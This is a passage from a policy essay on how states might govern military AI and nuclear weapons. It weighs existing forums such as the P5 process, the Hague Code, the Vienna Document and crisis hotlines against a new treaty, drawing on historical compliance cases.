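A new forum may not fill that gap. Su and colleagues consider a forum dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic because the nuclear-armed states trust one another so little and their technology is so unequal. They suggest looser venues as a first step, including Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an American initiative whose meetings have included India, Israel and Pakistan. Such a group could discuss AI in general terms, but states could not use it to explain a specific incident, such as a stray drone.

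Companies build much of the software but have no seat in any of these forums. They can join political agreements more easily than treaties. *Commitment and Compliance* (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons, 1999) summarises a three-year study of non-binding agreements directed by the law professor Dinah Shelton. In one of the study's cases, two conservation groups signed a memorandum on migratory species alongside governments. A software supplier could sign a memorandum promising to tell its defence ministry immediately when a product goes wrong abroad.

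### Whether governments keep political promises

At the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit, a meeting about keeping bomb material away from terrorists, 30 leaders made 67 national commitments, none of them legally binding. Two years later, governments had completed about 80 per cent of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Report Finds NSS Process on Track, But More Work To Do*. Over four summits, 53 states took more than 935 actions to improve nuclear security, according to the Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*.

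These figures are encouraging but probably overstate the summits' effect, because each government chose its own promises and some had surely planned the work already. If governments would have completed half of the 67 commitments anyway, the 2010 summit would account for only about 20 of the 54 they completed, though nobody knows the true share. Other voluntary schemes have done less well even before any such correction. Members of the Hague Code announced about 73 per cent of their launches in the better of the two years on record, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an average of 53 per cent for AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

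Shelton's study helps explain the differences. In it, governments kept specific promises better than vague ones, and did better when the other side had matching duties and somebody followed up. They were also better at keeping promises not to do something than promises to act. Most of the non-binding texts she studied supplemented binding law, and few stood alone.

Her results are hard to apply to military AI because the promises that are easier to keep can be harder to monitor. A state can keep a promise never to let software launch a nuclear weapon by refraining, which favours compliance, but outsiders cannot monitor it. A promise to announce large drone exercises is easy to monitor but requires the state to act. The best candidates are therefore promises that outsiders can monitor, with reminders and regular tests to make up for the effort they need.

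The legal scholar Kal Raustiala shows why comparing how often governments keep treaties with how often they keep political commitments could mislead. Agreements vary separately in whether they are binding, how much they require and whether anyone monitors them. Governments may, for example, have a perfect record of keeping a treaty because it requires nothing new of them.

Russia provides a better comparison, because the same government was party to several kinds of agreement at once. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews American assessments going back to 1984. Among the binding treaties, Russia kept to New START, but it tested and deployed a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and in 2007 it stopped carrying out the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. It applied the politically binding Vienna Document selectively. For example, it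 avoided announcing exercises with as many as 100,000 troops by presenting them as surprise drills.

Ford was a senior State Department official, and Russia denied breaking the missile treaty. Ford argues that Moscow complies when relations are good and cheats when they are bad, but that doesn't fully explain why Russia was still keeping to New START in 2020, when relations were very bad. New START also limited American forces, and inspectors had checked both sides until the pandemic. A state's benefits from an agreement and how easily others would catch it cheating seem to matter at least as much as whether the agreement is legally binding.

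One of Ford's older cases shows how a breach can be reversed. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American officials told Moscow they would conclude no new strategic weapons treaty until it fixed the problem. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union had begun dismantling the radar by 1991. The United States had leverage because Moscow still wanted a new treaty, and a state could put similar pressure on a partner that had broken a political commitment.

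Promises about matters of great value are the least likely to hold. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave assurances about Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* concludes from the memorandum's collapse that governments should stop using such assurances to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. But it isn't clear that a treaty would have protected Ukraine, since Russia seized Crimea despite having also recognised Ukraine's borders in a legally binding friendship treaty in 1997.

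The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts, considers treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave. The United States stayed in the 1972 missile defence treaty for thirty years before it withdrew. But Russia went on applying parts of the Vienna Document, a political agreement, for more than fourteen years after it suspended the legally binding treaty on conventional forces in Europe, probably because the Document demanded much less.

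Even partial compliance can be useful. If states announce three-quarters of their missile tests, a launch that matches a notice is more reassuring than one that doesn't, though an unannounced launch is little reason for alarm because a quarter of harmless tests are also unannounced. Political commitments can provide this modest reassurance, but they are not a reliable way to make a state give up a weapon it badly wants.

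### What a new subject does to an old forum

*The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (Rand, 2024) gives the best-developed warning that adding AI could harm existing forums, and recommends holding separate talks on AI first. Rand's main worry is linkage. A government asked to discuss AI in its command systems might first demand cuts in the missiles that threaten its forces, because those missiles are why it wants faster decisions. Progress on either issue would then depend on progress on the other. Russia has already refused arms control talks by linking them to the war in Ukraine.

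Rand also fears that vague discussion would exaggerate what AI can do and encourage an arms race. Diplomats could begin with a narrow topic, such as using AI to read satellite images when verifying a treaty.

Starting narrowly is sensible, but separate talks on AI would not remove the linkage with missiles. A state's decision time depends on both its software and its rival's missiles, and an official who wanted to bring up missiles could do so in any forum. The risk of linkage is greatest where members would have to reopen an agreed text, as with the Hague Code, and small on a message link.

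The NPT conference of May 2026 offers some evidence. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last drafts. The last draft dropped the wording on human control and a reference to interference with command systems, but it had fuller passages on crisis communication, contacts between armed forces and discussion of emerging technologies. Delegates could evidently drop a disputed AI principle without losing the practical measures around it. They adopted nothing, however, so it is impossible to know whether those measures would have survived a decision.

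### Stepping stone or substitute

A political measure could make a treaty less likely in two ways. It might relieve the pressure that would have led governments to negotiate, or it might give a reluctant government an alternative to cite when others ask for binding rules. The United States arguably uses non-binding guidelines this second way in Geneva, where it offers them in place of a protocol.

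Biological weapons are the best example of a political measure leading to a treaty. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them without asking for anything in return. American diplomats noticed a shift in the Soviet position in August 1970, the two governments submitted identical draft treaties in August 1971, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Bidgood and Revill add that the two powers had badly weakened Britain's original draft in the process.

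Outer space is a cleaner example. In 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1967 governments wrote the same prohibition into the Outer Space Treaty. Sometimes the route is less direct. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, and the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda. But by 1987 experts from the two sides had met six times, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two treaties limiting test explosions that they had signed in the 1970s.

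The 1991 presidential initiatives to cut tactical nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence on the other side. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, although reductions outside the initiatives contributed. No treaty on tactical weapons followed. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* reports that the United States says Russia never destroyed everything it promised to, and that the two sides have negotiated no further cuts or transparency measures for these weapons since the early 1990s.

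The 1991 pledges probably did not displace a treaty at the time. The Soviet Union had just survived a coup attempt and would dissolve within three months, and no negotiation could have finished by then. The chance for a treaty was lost later, when the emergency had passed and neither government went back to formalize the pledges.

The general trend in American diplomacy looks more worrying. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) find in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and the executive agreements that presidents make without the Senate's two-thirds vote. But formal treaty-making had already been declining for decades. Presidents may have turned to informal agreements because the Senate was blocking treaties, in which case the informal agreements are a result of that decline rather than its cause.

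Scharre and Lamberth find that successful arms control often builds on earlier rules for similar weapons. The ban on cluster munitions, for instance, followed the one on landmines. This somewhat supports the stepping-stone view, though these successes may just reflect a period when governments were willing to agree.

These cases suggest that political measures need not crowd out treaties. Nixon had a British draft treaty to endorse when he made his announcement, whereas Bush and Gorbachev left no negotiation on tactical weapons that could be resumed. The cases don't establish that political measures usually lead to treaties, and Bidgood and Revill warn against generalising from their three.

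### Rules written by the nuclear powers

States without nuclear weapons have a different complaint, which is that closed forums let the nuclear powers write their own rules. Kimball describes how the five nuclear powers removed from the 2026 NPT draft every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, leaving a call for constructive dialogue. If they also wrote the standards for AI in nuclear command, they would probably choose ones they already met, as the three Western powers did with their 2022 pledge.

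States also disagree about principle. According to Su and colleagues, the American-led declaration of 2023 lost its nuclear clause because officials from non-nuclear states questioned it. In closed meetings, these officials worried that a promise of human control, which Washington meant as a safeguard, might legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

These are good reasons for governments to discuss AI outside the P5 process as well, but weaker reasons to keep it out of that process. P5 officials won't talk about their warning systems in front of 190 governments, and a false alarm in one of those systems would endanger every country. A majority of states can write a treaty without the nuclear powers, as they did when they banned nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

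Su and colleagues suggest that a UN disarmament body could commission a study asking all states which risks from AI and nuclear weapons they consider most urgent. The P5 states might then have to respond to a list of risks they did not write. The other forums also include more states than the P5 process does. The OSCE, for example, decides by consensus, so Ireland can block a decision just as Russia can.

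### The missing will

Some sceptics think the choice between existing forums and a new treaty hardly matters, because the main obstacle is a lack of political will, which neither would fix. RSIS describes a collapse of trust and says the leading powers have almost no interest in commitments that would constrain them. Péczeli also considers mistrust and unwillingness bigger obstacles than any technical difficulty.

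The sceptics are right that a change of venue cannot create political will. In February 2022 Russia had a procedure for explaining what its troops were doing and chose not to use it. But some measures need much less will than others. A US president who wants a treaty needs a rival's signature, the votes of 67 senators and inspectors with access to secret sites, while a government that wants to add a landing area to its missile notices only has to instruct the office that already sends them. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger against proposals to limit military AI than against proposals to explain it.

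Political will can also appear suddenly. The hotline was only a proposal until the Cuban missile crisis. In 1991, the attempted coup made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and a budget deficit made cuts attractive. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's reciprocal cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Governments that had already agreed on a message format or a set of terms could act at once when such an opportunity arose. Otherwise, it might pass before their first meeting.

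### The forums and a treaty compared

The table covers four risks: shorter decision time, false warnings, autonomous systems that act in ways nobody intended, and the exposure of hidden nuclear forces. The times are estimates.

| Course | Who is in | Risks it reaches | Time to first effect | Who can block it | How others notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | China, France, Russia, UK, US | False warnings and decision time, by explaining procedures | Months for a discussion; years for agreed terms | Any of the five | Rarely; through intelligence or gaps in national reports |
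| Hague Code | 145 states, without China or Pakistan | False warnings caused by missile tests | Weeks for one state's fuller notices; years for a common rule | Any member present, for a common rule | Satellites and radars detect an unannounced launch |
| Vienna Document | 57 OSCE states, but Russia no longer applies it | Unintended actions near borders | Months among willing states | Any member, for a change to the text | Inspections, satellites, an unanswered question |
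| Crisis hotlines | Usually two states | Unintended actions; false warnings if time allows | Months where a link exists | Either government | A message goes unanswered |
| New treaty | States that join; the US and Russia oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons | Potentially all four; the Geneva talks cover only weapons | About 2031 for a Geneva protocol | Any party in Geneva; outside it, nobody, but major powers can stay away | Partly from wiring and test records, hardly from software |

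Only a treaty could in principle do much to keep hidden forces from being detected, for instance by barring tracking drones from the waters where a rival's missile submarines patrol. But the rival would have to disclose roughly where those waters are, which no navy is likely to do.

### Running the courses together

A government can pursue a treaty and use the existing forums at the same time, which makes most of the objections above easier to answer. A predictable weakness of doing both is that a reluctant state can always say another forum is dealing with the matter, as Russia did at the OSCE. Supporters could reduce this problem by openly dividing up the subject. The Geneva talks would cover what autonomous weapons may do, the P5 process would cover nuclear command, the OSCE would cover military exercises, and hotlines would cover incidents.

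The quickest start would be for one government to act alone. Based on their cases, Bidgood and Revill recommend that the state give private notice, say clearly what the measure covers, and prove publicly that it is carrying it out. Gorbachev told Reagan about his test moratorium by letter and announced it publicly the next day, which convinced American officials that it was a stunt. In 1991, Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and telephoned him before going on television. The United States could tell Beijing privately that it will announce its large uncrewed exercises in the western Pacific for a year, and then do so whether or not China reciprocates.

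In their cases, rivals were more willing to reciprocate in 1991, when both had finished modernising their arsenals, than in 1985, when the United States was still modernising its own. Military AI is still advancing quickly, so if a state gave up a capability now, others might well not follow. A state would lose less by offering an explanation or a notice that nobody reciprocated, which is a reason to start with those.

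To avoid repeating what happened with tactical nuclear weapons, each political measure could include a date, perhaps in 2029, by which the participants must decide whether to make it binding, revise it or drop it. They would then have two years of notices and test messages on which to base the decision. The parties to a later treaty on AI could also send their notices through the risk reduction centres, as the parties to New START did, instead of creating another link.

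States need not wait for any of this to negotiate one short treaty, a ban on nuclear weapons that can launch or choose their targets without a human decision. Su and colleagues propose the ban as a near-term goal and note that no such weapon is thought to be in operation. The treaty would therefore write down a restraint that states already seem to observe, much as the 1922 Washington naval limits, which Péczeli discusses, partly wrote down restraints that tight budgets had already imposed on the great powers. Su and colleagues add that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional arms, because states could otherwise evade it by calling a nuclear drone conventional. This wider scope would make the treaty harder to negotiate, because armed forces want autonomous conventional drones.

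The UN secretary-general's disarmament advisory board is considering the order of these steps. The secretary-general asked it to examine how to reduce near-term risks while preparing for arms control. UNIDIR (2026) published the board's interim findings in August, and the full recommendations are due in June 2027. Governments could then take them into the Geneva talks more than a year before the draft on autonomous weapons is due.
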